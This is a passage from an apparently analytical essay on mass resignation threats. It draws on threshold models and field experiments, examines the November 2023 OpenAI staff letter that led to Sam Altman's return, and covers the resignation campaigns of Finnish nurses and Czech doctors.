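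If the 100 engineers in the earlier example have thresholds from 0 to 99 for signing, all 100 sign. But suppose each engineer's threshold for leaving is 20 higher, so that these thresholds run from 20 to 119. Nobody leaves when the deadline passes, because even the boldest engineer is waiting for 20 others to go, and managers who understood this could ignore the letter even though everyone had signed it.

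An outside employer can change the result, depending on whom it hires. Suppose a rival makes 20 engineers offers good enough that they will leave whatever the others do. If these are the 20 who were keenest to sign, the departures stop there, because the next person is waiting for 40. But all 100 leave if the offers go to the 20 who were most reluctant, because the keenest engineer was waiting for exactly 20 departures and the rest follow in order. A rival that makes the offer to the entire staff doesn't have to choose whom to target.

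Resignations also differ from riots and petitions because the people who take part are soon out of their colleagues' sight. If 60 engineers leave for the same reason over a year, in ones and twos, the remaining staff may never see more than a handful going at a time. A colleague who would resign once 30 others had could stay all year without realizing that 30 had left. Resignations that take effect on the same day are much easier to count.

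Departures can make staying more attractive. In the earlier pay example where one engineer alone produces 4 units and two together produce 6, an engineer's pay rises from 4/3 to 2 when the other leaves. If one alone produces 2, pay falls from 5/3 to 1. When team members can cover for each other, each exit therefore gives the rest a reason to stay and ask for a raise. In teams that need everyone, each exit makes the next more likely. In Granovetter's model, each person can change their mind only once. He acknowledged that someone might join at 50% and drop out at 90%, and that the number of participants may then never settle. An example would be a signer who withdraws because 500 others have made her signature unnecessary.

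### Why nobody can forecast a cascade

Thresholds are hard to measure before people act. Granovetter suggested estimating them afterwards from the order in which people joined. He described an attempt by David Dozier, who had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to work out how a woman's background related to her threshold, then predicted the outcome in the other five. His predictions were worse than those of ordinary methods when background explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and far better when it explained more. Even the better predictions had a limitation, because some of the background data could not have existed before the events they were supposed to predict.

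AI companies provide far less evidence. Few have faced a mass threat to resign, and thresholds don't carry over from one dispute to another. An engineer who would join 50 colleagues in quitting to bring back a popular chief executive might want 500 to quit with her over a safety test. In *The Logic of Revolutions*, Kuran and Romero (2019) describe revolutions as typically unforeseeable for the same reason, that much of what decides whether a person joins is unobservable. Asking employees would help only if they answered honestly, and publishing their answers could change those answers. Kuran pointed out that announcing a high potential for revolt might set one off or prompt the authorities to prevent it.

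Not every sudden success is a cascade, and acts that fail to start one are easily forgotten. Tens of Tunisians had set themselves on fire before the street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi did so and started the Arab Spring, but hardly anyone outside Tunisia remembers them. A sudden rush of signatures also does not prove that people were following one another. Granovetter, borrowing an example from Max Weber, noted that a whole street may put up umbrellas when it starts to rain without anyone copying anyone. Similarly, if 95% of a company's staff sign a letter within a day, each may have been angry about the same news. To distinguish copying from a shared reaction, a researcher would have to show different people different counts of participants and see whether their decisions changed. This is possible in experiments on tipping points and turnout but hardly ever in a real dispute.

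## What experiments and workplace data show about joint quitting

*Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment of this kind on a real protest, the 2016 edition of Hong Kong's annual 1 July pro-democracy march. A week before the march, the economists asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go, and offered small payments for guessing how many fellow students did. About 17% planned to go. The day before the march, the economists gave this figure to a random two thirds of their 1,234 subjects. Two weeks after the march, they asked all the subjects whether they had gone.

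If the students had thresholds like those in Granovetter's model, the figure should have encouraged those who had guessed too low and put off those who had guessed too high. The opposite happened. The percentages in the study correspond to these numbers of students:

| Student's earlier guess | Marched, among those not told | Marched, among those told |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 17% | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
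| Above 17% | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Only 37 students reported marching, and the researchers could not verify their reports. The fall among students who guessed low is statistically weak, but the rise among those who guessed high is harder to attribute to chance. A wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain the rise either, because students who learned that a march was less popular than they thought were unlikely to see that as encouragement to go.

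Cantoni and colleagues found some support for three explanations. Students may have felt less needed at a large march, they thought the government more likely to crack down on one, and those who wanted to show unusual commitment could do so better at a small one. An employee who expects a pledge to reach its quorum without her has the same reason to free-ride as a student who feels less needed. But the march took place every year under a government that still mostly tolerated protest, so a student who stayed at home could go next time. Cantoni and colleagues thought that people might behave more as threshold models predict in a one-off protest that will end with the movement either winning or being crushed. A threat to resign on Friday looks more like that kind of protest, but organisers still can't assume that a high count of likely signers will bring in more.

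Taking part once may matter more than being told how many others plan to. In a later experiment, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (*Persistent Political Engagement*, 2020) used indirect incentives to get randomly chosen students to attend one march. Those students were more likely to attend another a year later, although their political views had not changed. Staff who have signed a petition together may likewise be easier to recruit for a resignation threat, even if the petition failed.

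### Committed minorities

People follow one another more readily when they gain by matching. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them into 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who kept using a different name whatever their partners did.

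In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, where confederates made up between 25% and 31%, at least 72% of the other members were using it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success, much as replacing one engineer stopped the walkout in Granovetter's model.

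Centola and colleagues' experiment does not show that a quarter of a lab's staff can get the rest to quit. The researchers did not expect 25% to be a universal figure, and in their model it rises when people remember more of their past encounters. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives 20% to 30% as the typical range in this line of research, depending on the setting. A larger problem is that the payoffs differ. A player who kept using the old name lost money every time she met someone using the new one, but an engineer who stays after a quarter of her colleagues resign faces no such penalty and may get a raise. Employees who resign also do so only once, whereas the confederates could keep repeating the new name for dozens of rounds.

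The experiment is a better guide to what people feel able to say at work. If a quarter of a research team openly discuss what would make them leave, the others may find it awkward to treat the subject as taboo.

### Correcting mistaken beliefs about colleagues

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested whether people hold back because they misjudge what others privately think. The participants were 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, who attended in sessions of 30 from the same neighbourhood. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session had agreed, although the average man knew half of the people in the room.

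The researchers told half the men the true number for their session. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were not told the number, 23% chose the service. Being told it raised the share by 9 percentage points, and all of the increase came from men who had guessed too low.

Three to five months later, the correction had raised the share of wives who had applied for a job outside the home by 10 points, from 6%, and the share who had been to an interview by 5 points, from 1%. The study was too small to detect a change in how many had jobs. The effect shrank as the step got bigger, and one would expect the same of signing and resigning. But a separate trial with a survey company found a change in whether women took outside work. About 300 women could choose between interviewing people by phone from home and doing it in shopping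 malls, which paid 20% more. Among those who first learned that 82% of young married men approved of women working outside the home, the share who turned up for the mall job was 11 points higher than the 15% among the rest.

True information about other people made the Saudis more willing to act and the Hong Kong students less willing, but the two groups learned different things. The Saudis learned that others approved, which reduced the stigma, and a family gains just as much from a second income when the neighbours have one too. The students learned that others would act, which made their own effort seem less necessary. Both effects apply to a pledge to resign, because signing is less risky when colleagues approve of it but less necessary when they sign too. An organiser might therefore do better to publish how many staff think a release is reckless than how many intend to sign, at least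 until the quorum is close.

Staff at a frontier lab may misjudge their colleagues' views less. In a further survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, men who often discussed women's work with male friends and relatives had only very small misperceptions, and AI researchers often talk about catastrophe. But they probably talk less about what would make them resign, and people who judge their peers' views correctly on one question may still misjudge them on a related one. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely confirmed the underestimation among students in Riyadh, but found markedly different patterns for questions about how women's work affects the family. A staff poll would therefore have to ask directly about resigning.

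### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

Tabarrok's proposal to pay people who sign up to a scheme if the scheme fails has done well in experiments. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) reported the first, and found that subjects responded to the bonuses largely as the theory predicted, with some systematic deviations. The 2021 experiment by Cason and colleagues was closer to a real campaign. In it, 280 undergraduates in groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project while watching the total grow. Each member knew only what the project was worth to her, an amount between 20 and 100. If the group fell short, everyone got their money back, and in two versions they also got a bonus of 20% of what they had offered.

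| Bonus if the project fails | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 86 |
| 20% on all contributions | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 29 |
| 20% on contributions in the first minute | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 50 |

Every project was worth much more to its group than it cost, yet more than half failed without a bonus. A money-back guarantee alone was apparently not enough when people didn't know how much the others valued the project, as Bagnoli and Lipman had feared. Without a bonus, groups that started slowly seldom recovered, because members who saw little early cooperation were less likely to contribute later. Paying the bonus only to early contributors worked about as well as paying it to everybody (the difference was not statistically significant) and cost less. The organiser of a pledge could do the same by rewarding, say, the first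 50 signers.

These students could free-ride, but they couldn't earn a premium for refusing. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a newer experiment by the same team in which owners of separate assets each decided whether to sell. The sale went through only if enough of them agreed, and those who held out could earn more than those who sold. By the second half of the sessions, a bonus paid to willing sellers when the sale failed had raised the number of sales by 35%, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often as without it. An employee who hopes that others will risk their jobs to stop a release is in much the same position as an owner who holds out.

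The sums were tiny. In the 2021 experiment, a typical contribution of 30 experimental dollars was worth 60 cents, and the bonus on it was worth 12 cents. A 20% bonus on the roughly $16 million of unvested stock that an average Anthropic employee held at the listing would be $3.2 million. An organiser wouldn't need to pay that much, because a signer whose pledge fails keeps her job and her stock, so the bonus has to cover only the damage from having signed. More seriously, the students could not take back their contributions. The experiments therefore show how to get people to sign up when signing is binding, but not how many would keep a promise to resign.

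### How quitting spreads at work

Evidence on people who actually quit comes from ordinary workplaces. Krackhardt and Porter (1986) mapped communication among fast-food workers and found that departures clustered among people in similar positions in the network. *Network Perceptions and Turnover in Three Organizations* (2010) examines the same question in two studies across three fast-food restaurants. But people in similar network positions may also share a shift and a bad manager, so clustered departures don't prove that one departure caused another.

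*Turnover Contagion* (Felps, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009) found that employees were more likely to quit if their co-workers were loosely attached to their jobs or looking for other work, even after accounting for the employee's own attachment. Attachment included how well people fitted in, whom they knew and what they would lose by leaving. The first study surveyed 8,663 employees in about 1,000 departments of an American company that runs golf courses, clubs and resorts, then recorded who quit over the next 18 months. The second covered 45 branches of a regional bank and also asked about job hunting.

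These people weren't randomly assigned to departments, so something that affected a whole department could still explain part of the result. *The turnover contagion process*, a later review, finds abundant evidence that quitting breeds quitting, but also finds that researchers have no clear definition of contagion. If the effect is real, an engineer's millions of dollars in unvested stock help a frontier lab retain her co-workers too, because they are less likely to look for another job when she isn't looking.

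The finding that quitting spreads conflicts with the Hong Kong result, but the golf-club and bank employees mostly had their own reasons to go. A waiter who leaves for better pay benefits just as much if three colleagues have already gone, whereas an engineer who resigns to stop a release has less reason to if enough others have resigned to stop it without her. Protest resignations would therefore probably spread less readily than the data on ordinary quitting suggest.

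*The development of a process model of collective turnover* (Bartunek, Huang and Walsh, 2008) uses three case studies to describe how members of a group come to quit together. The process begins when two or more of them are unhappy about something that nobody puts right. As they talk, their separate bad experiences become a shared grievance, and the process escalates until several of them leave at about the same time. Because the study started with groups that did leave, it doesn't show how often similar conversations end without a joint departure.

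Where people go seems to depend on why they leave. *When it rains, it pours*, a study of 25 group departures in China, found that groups driven out by shared dissatisfaction tended to scatter. Groups that moved together to one employer had usually received an attractive offer, while those that founded a company had spread enthusiasm for it among themselves. This suggests that a safety team that is only unhappy would be more likely to scatter than to leave as a group, unless a rival lab or a startup gave its members somewhere to go together.

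### What a company loses

Managers deciding whether to give in to a resignation threat need to estimate how much damage the departures would do. Heavey, Holwerda and Hausknecht (2013), in *Causes and Consequences of Collective Turnover*, combined 694 results from 82 studies and found that higher turnover generally went with worse performance. *Turnover, social capital losses, and performance* found that, in 38 restaurants of one chain, losing staff relationships did more visible harm where few people usually left. A research team that has worked together for years may be similarly vulnerable. But people also leave businesses that are already failing, so poor performance may partly cause turnover.

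Unexpected deaths avoid that problem because the firm's prospects don't cause them. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger and Heining studied about 34,000 such deaths at German firms. On average, the remaining workers' pay rose, most clearly for those in the same occupation as the person who died. When a manager or highly skilled worker died, pay fell for colleagues in other occupations. This fits the earlier two-employee examples, in which the effect on pay depended on whether a colleague could cover for the person who left. The effect on pay was also stronger where the firm had few outside candidates to hire, as a lab would after losing engineers who know how to run its largest training jobs.

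But these were single deaths, and firms could spread the work among the remaining staff. A collective threat depends on the loss of 60 people harming a company far more than 60 times as much as the loss of one. Neither the deaths nor the restaurant data can show whether it does.

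## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday in November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, and by Wednesday he was back in his job.

Much of what happened inside OpenAI became public later, when Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left in 2018, sued the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission. People from both sides of the dismissal testified at the trial in May 2026. The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, but the verdict doesn't settle whether the board was right about Altman, because the lawsuit was about the company's turn toward profit.

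### From the dismissal to Microsoft's offer

A nonprofit's board governed all of OpenAI, including the for-profit subsidiary that sold ChatGPT. Three of the board's six members worked at the company: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. When it announced Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) noted that the independent directors held no equity. Investors and staff did not elect the board, so they had no formal way to overrule it.

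On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed the document that ended Altman's employment, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They announced his removal on Friday, and the only reason they gave was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) noted reports of three more departures, including that of research director Jakub Pachocki.

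The staff had little evidence on which to judge the decision. Sutskever had set out the case against Altman in a 52-page memo, which began by accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying". But he had sent it only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared it would leak. According to the October 2025 *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Employees instead had an internal message from the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, who attributed the dismissal to "a breakdown in communication" and ruled out malfeasance.

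Over the weekend, the directors looked for a way to run OpenAI without Altman and discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that he was very unhappy about the idea and the other directors were a lot more supportive. The talks soon ended over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. In live coverage of the trial, Lopatto (2026) reported that Toner thought putting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of OpenAI was worth considering "among our set of difficult options".

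Meanwhile, investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were trying to get Altman reinstated. Microsoft, which had pledged as much as $13 billion to OpenAI, was preparing in case they failed. By Saturday its lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company for Altman and anyone who followed him, according to internal documents shown in court and reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

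Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate their return. That night the directors turned them down and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them in a new research subsidiary.

### What the signers demanded and promised

The letter became public on Monday morning. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reproduced its central passage, in which the signers said they "may choose to resign from OpenAI" and join the Microsoft subsidiary. They said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone, and that they would "take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands.

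The first of the two statements leaves each signer free to stay, while the second sounds like a promise but gives no date. A signer who hadn't left a week later could have pointed to the word "may" in the first. Schelling's argument that an uncertain threat can be strong enough applies here, because the directors had to consider what 700 people would each decide during an angry week.

The board accepted most of what the signers asked for. News of an agreement came on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman was back the next day.

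| Demand | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| All current directors resign | Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, but D'Angelo stayed |
| Two independent newcomers take the lead on the board, with Bret Taylor and Will Hurd suggested as examples | Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined; Hurd did not |
| Altman and Brockman return | Both got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an internal investigation |

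The concessions on the other side were real but short-lived. In March 2024, the investigating law firm concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

### From 500 signatures to 747

The technology journalist Kara Swisher reported on Monday morning that 505 of 700 employees had signed. OpenAI had about 770 employees, so this was roughly two thirds of the staff. By the afternoon, the number of signatures had passed 700. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725 on Tuesday, but The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* put the count at 747, or 97% of the staff, by the end of Monday.

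Over the weekend, hundreds of employees had posted hearts on X in support of Altman's return, and many had written that "OpenAI is nothing without its people". The posts showed employees how widely their colleagues supported him, much as a published poll would have. The letter then turned that support into a threat to resign.

The executives were also on the signers' side. The first name on the letter was that of Murati, who had been running the company until the night before. An engineer who signs a protest against a product release usually has to worry about how her managers will react, but OpenAI's engineers had more reason that Monday to worry about their managers' reaction if they didn't sign.

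Some evidence suggests that people felt pressured. Toner said in May 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The Irish Times reported that staff increasingly pressured Sutskever over the weekend to change sides, and by Monday he had signed a letter calling for his own resignation from the board. Neither account indicates how many of the 747 signatories would have preferred not to sign.

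Altman had some part in the letter's timing. He and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, which Field reviewed after they became trial exhibits. Altman asked her in one message whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. She answered that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want Altman's "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking). The letter was therefore partly a tactic in a negotiation that executives were already conducting, although this doesn't make the signatures any less sincere.

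### What moved the directors

Murati had grounds for thinking that the directors didn't care. During the crisis, the executive team met the board and warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that Toner said the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. The signers made this one of their main charges against the board, according to the fuller text of the letter in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*.

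Toner's answer was less strange than it sounded to people whose jobs were at stake. The nonprofit's purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and a company can become an obstacle to that. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would have been right, but he was sure this was not such a case.

A resignation threat has little force against a director who thinks this way, however many people sign it. L, the loss if the staff leave, is small because she doesn't much mind losing the company and has no shares that would fall in value.

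Microsoft's offer changed this because the staff would now reassemble under Altman instead of dispersing, in a for-profit company where the nonprofit's directors had no authority. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers it ran on, so the new subsidiary could probably have continued much of the same work. The directors had dismissed Altman because they didn't trust him to run a frontier lab, but if they held firm, he would probably run one at Microsoft with even less supervision. The offer therefore lowered D, the value of sticking to the decision, as well as raising p, the chance that people would leave.

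Toner's testimony supports this interpretation. She said the offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She also said Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat to leave and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Toner was explaining a defeat two and a half years later, and she may have found it easier to attribute it to Microsoft than to her own mistakes. But she was one of the people the letter was meant to persuade, and her account fits the order of events.

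### Whether any one pressure would have been enough

The board held out for another day after almost everyone had signed. The Irish Times reported that it was still "prepared to test employees' willingness to quit" at that point. If no employer had been waiting to hire the staff, the directors might have held out longer in the hope that people would calm down. But the number of signatures certainly mattered. If only 80 people had signed, OpenAI could have lost them all to Microsoft and continued under Shear.

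Microsoft's offer to Altman and Brockman was public before the letter was, and the directors did not back down in response. The letter showed how many employees might accept jobs at Microsoft too. AI researchers could have found work elsewhere, since rivals were already contacting them and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, had publicly offered to match their salaries. But Microsoft gave them a single place where they could all go and work under Altman, as they wanted.

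The investors had been pushing for Altman's return since the weekend but had not succeeded by Sunday night. They had no votes on the nonprofit's board. By Monday some of them were exploring legal action, and one person at a venture fund said a lawsuit might come the next day. The two sides then reached an agreement, so it is unknown whether a lawsuit would have worked. Investors could also have refused OpenAI more money, but that would have taken months to hurt the company.

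OpenAI's staff were also waiting for a tender offer, in which Thrive Capital was to lead the purchase of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk, and it went ahead after he returned. This gave employees a strong financial reason to want him back, but it could not have moved directors who owned no shares. Unvested or unsold shares normally keep people from resigning. But with the sale in doubt and the company in turmoil, those shares were losing value whether their owners stayed or left, so resigning would have cost employees less money than before.

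The senior signatures showed the directors how isolated they were. Early on Monday, Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning because Sutskever had signed. But his signature did not give Altman's supporters control of the board, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still outnumbered him three to one. Murati's signature may have done the board more damage, since the directors had chosen her to lead the company. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, did not realise "that she was the wind", and failed to see how much her support could have done to make Altman's removal legitimate.

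The last advantage was that the directors could meet the signers' demands in an evening. They had to hold a vote and find replacements, two of whom the letter suggested, but did not have to find money, withdraw a product or solve a research problem. Everyone would also know at once whether they had complied. Those features could not have forced the directors to act, but a demand for "a serious commitment to safety" would have allowed weeks of discussion in which the anger could fade.

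None of these pressures seems likely to have succeeded alone. The most plausible minimum is near-unanimity among staff, an employer ready to hire them, and a demand the board could meet quickly. But this is a judgement about one case, and all the pressures were present by Monday night, so we can't test what would have happened without Microsoft.

The letter shows that the staff of a frontier lab can reverse a decision by its highest authority without a formal say in it or a mass walkout. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if staff fought their own executives. In November 2023, the executives, the investors and the company's largest partner all wanted the same outcome as the staff, and only a few part-time directors opposed it. In a dispute over postponing a profitable model, most of those allies would probably oppose the staff. Organisers would also need several times as many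 signatures now that OpenAI has grown.

### Would they have gone to Microsoft?

The agreement came before the staff had to decide whether to carry out their threat. Brockman and three researchers had already resigned on Friday, and dozens more employees announced their resignations when the board appointed Shear. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, prepared for more departures. He testified that he expected people to leave in large numbers and did not want recruiters to hire them away one by one. According to Courthouse News, he also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk's xAI.

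The same testimony suggests that the staff might not all have joined Microsoft if they had left OpenAI. On Monday morning, Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support for the team and told him it was very important not to lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk.

Employees also had reasons to hope they would never have to leave. The letter mentioned positions at Microsoft but nothing about replacing the shares they would leave behind. Altman was still trying to get his old job back, although he later testified that he could have had a "much easier life" at Microsoft, California Insider reported. For many signers, Microsoft's job offer was probably most useful as a way to ensure they could stay at OpenAI.

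The signers could be sincere without wanting to resign. Daniel, the engineer in the opening example, doesn't want to resign either. But their reluctance means that the 747 signatures don't show how many people would have left. If a third had left for several different companies, OpenAI would have been badly damaged, but Altman would not have had a ready-made replacement for it. The directors might then have accepted the damage. They gave in without learning whether they had avoided a partial loss like this or a mass move to join Altman.

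### Why people signed

Three signers explained their reasons under oath, so their explanations carry the most weight. All three said they wanted to prevent something worse, and none presented Altman as a good manager.

Sutskever had spent at least a year thinking about how to remove Altman. He stayed off the internet for most of the weekend after the dismissal and at first did not know about Microsoft's plan to take in the staff, according to *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (Reuters, 2026). He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. When most of them threatened to quit, he changed sides. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he testified, as quoted in *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026). He called the reversal "a Hail Mary" (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

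Sutskever's reasons for signing illustrate how people can join a threat aimed at them. He still believed what he had written about Altman, but he signed because so many others had signed or were about to, and because he thought the company would not survive if they followed through.

Murati took a similar position. She testified that Altman had created chaos and said opposite things to different people. Yet she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the board to justify removing him. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she said, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

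Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's policy and "AGI readiness" teams, signed for a different reason. She feared that if Altman did not return, the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would take safety less seriously. The letter threatened that move, but she signed it to help prevent it. Her case is a reason not to treat the letter as a vote on safety, because employees who cared a great deal about the dangers of AI and employees who never thought about them could both sign it, for opposite reasons.

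Money as a motive is harder to assess, because few people would say in court that they had signed to protect a share sale. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not been concerned about losing his equity. His lawyer told him not to reveal what it was worth at the time, but Reuters reported that by May 2026 his stake was worth about $7 billion. All three explanations also reflect well on the people who gave them, though they may still be true. Someone with valuable shares in a company that seems about to collapse can sincerely want to save both the company and the shares, and may not be able to say which motive came first.

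### A rescue, or the defeat of a check

The more favourable account is that employees saved OpenAI from directors who were handling a serious matter badly. Sutskever himself came to think the process had been rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo named several people the directors might want to talk to, but he knew of no conversations with them. He had relied heavily on what Murati told him, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Nadella said he couldn't get a straight answer from the directors about why they had acted, and called their handling of it "amateur city". Eight days after Altman's return, Taylor (2023) said the new board's first task was "stabilizing the company", which most of the signers had said they wanted.

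On the other account, people with a lot of money at stake defeated a board that existed to restrain them. OpenAI had given control to directors who held no shares so that they could put the mission ahead of profit. The staff, investors and Microsoft combined to undo the board's first use of that power against the chief executive, and did so within five days. Microsoft then had a say in choosing the new directors. Nadella acknowledged that he had vetoed some candidates and approved others, and that he had "proposed mostly general business leaders" because he did not think the challenge was safety. Taylor answered in court that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one.

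Soon after leaving the board, Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* that Altman's dismissal "wasn't about AI safety, it was about a lack of trust" (reported by Fortune, 2023). In her 2026 testimony, she said there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (quoted in Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Trust and safety are connected, because directors who meet every few weeks depend on the chief executive to tell them about safety problems. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

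The accounts are partly compatible, since the directors may have had good reasons to distrust Altman and still have dismissed him in a way that nearly wrecked the company. But the staff were poorly placed to judge the board's oversight, though the second account is often taken to mean that they knowingly rejected it. They had one sentence of explanation from the directors, a senior executive's message ruling out malfeasance, and no sign from Murati that her own complaints had contributed to the dismissal. If the board had shown them the evidence on Friday, some might have refused to sign on Monday. The letter is good evidence of how employees respond to a largely unexplained decision that threatens their company, but not of how they would respond to a well-explained one.

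## Mass resignation threats by doctors, nurses and government lawyers

OpenAI's staff had executives, investors and Microsoft on their side and never had to carry out their threat. Doctors and nurses in several countries have threatened to resign when both their employers and their governments opposed them, and some did leave. At the US Justice Department, a few senior lawyers got their way without a union or a public letter.

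### Giving notice with a date on it

In autumn 2007 the Finnish health workers' union Tehy demanded a 24% pay rise from the municipal employers who ran most of the country's hospitals. Other unions had accepted about 11%. Tehy announced that 12,800 members would quit on 19 November and that another 2,000 were ready to follow, according to Reuters' *Finnish nurses threaten mass resignations over pay* (2007). The first group made up about 40% of Tehy's members at the hospitals involved, according to Eurofound's *Nurses' union rejects pay offer and calls for industrial action* (2007). To make these members harder to replace, Tehy told nurses elsewhere not to apply for the vacant posts. It also insisted that nobody would return until the employers took everyone back.

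The union collected the signatures and handed the employers lists of names. The employers replied that each nurse had to resign personally. The blog post *How to resign* (2007) quotes a news report in which a labour law professor agreed with the employers. Parliament then passed an emergency law, which took effect two days before the deadline. According to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *The President of the Republic Ratified the Patient Safety Act* (2007), the law let provincial authorities order nurses to work for up to a week at a time, even after they had given notice, and back the order with a fine.

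The two sides settled late on 18 November. EPSU's *Nurses' mass resignations avoided as union signs deal* reports a raise of 22% to 28% over four years. The nurses had asked for roughly that percentage over two and a half years. Only Tehy's members received the raise. Olson thought large groups need this kind of separate reward, but members who had never offered to resign received it too.

In March 2010 the Czech hospital doctors' union, LOK-SČL, launched a campaign of threatened resignations called "Thank you, we're leaving". It demanded basic pay, before overtime, of 1.5 to 3 times the national average wage, according to *Historické vítězství lékařů* (2011), an account in *Tempus Medicorum*, the magazine of the Czech Medical Chamber, which supported the doctors. The union first collected declarations of intent to resign. Radio Prague International's *Thousands of doctors promise to leave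 hospitals if pay is not increased* reported more than 3,000, with up to 80% of doctors signing in some hospitals. By the end of December, 3,830 doctors, about 24% of those in state hospitals, had given formal notice that would end their jobs on 1 March 2011.

The union's chairman, Martin Engel, said afterwards that almost every doctor who had declared they would resign went on to give notice. He was especially grateful to the first people who joined, because he could not yet tell them that thousands of others had. Many doctors could also find work elsewhere. In BBC News' *Czech doctors go for broke*, one said he was already applying for jobs in Ireland and the United Kingdom.

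The health minister, Leoš Heger, didn't believe them. "Doctors will not simply leave, and if so, they will come back," he said, as quoted in Eurofound's *Hospital doctors’ resignation campaign* (2011). Some officials argued that the departures would help them reorganise the hospitals. But Engel knew that in many places nearly the whole anaesthesia, surgery or neurology department had given notice, so hospitals would suffer far more than people might expect from the 24% figure. The government made its first offer on 28 January, halfway through the notice period.

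According to Eurofound's *Nurses divided over doctors’ resignation campaign* (2011), Heger promised hospitals 2 billion crowns but at first refused to guarantee that doctors would get the money or that hospitals would take them back. On 17 February, 12 days before the notices expired, he signed an agreement that immediately raised basic pay by 21% to 36% and promised the full 1.5 to 3 times the average wage by 2013. Prosecutors had meanwhile rejected complaints of extortion on the grounds that nobody can be denied the right to give notice, even if thousands do so on the same day.

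Formal resignation notices are a much stronger threat than a letter like the one OpenAI employees signed. Once the Czech doctors had filed theirs, they could stay only if their employers agreed, so the government had what Schelling called the "last clear chance" to prevent their departure.

### When the doctors left

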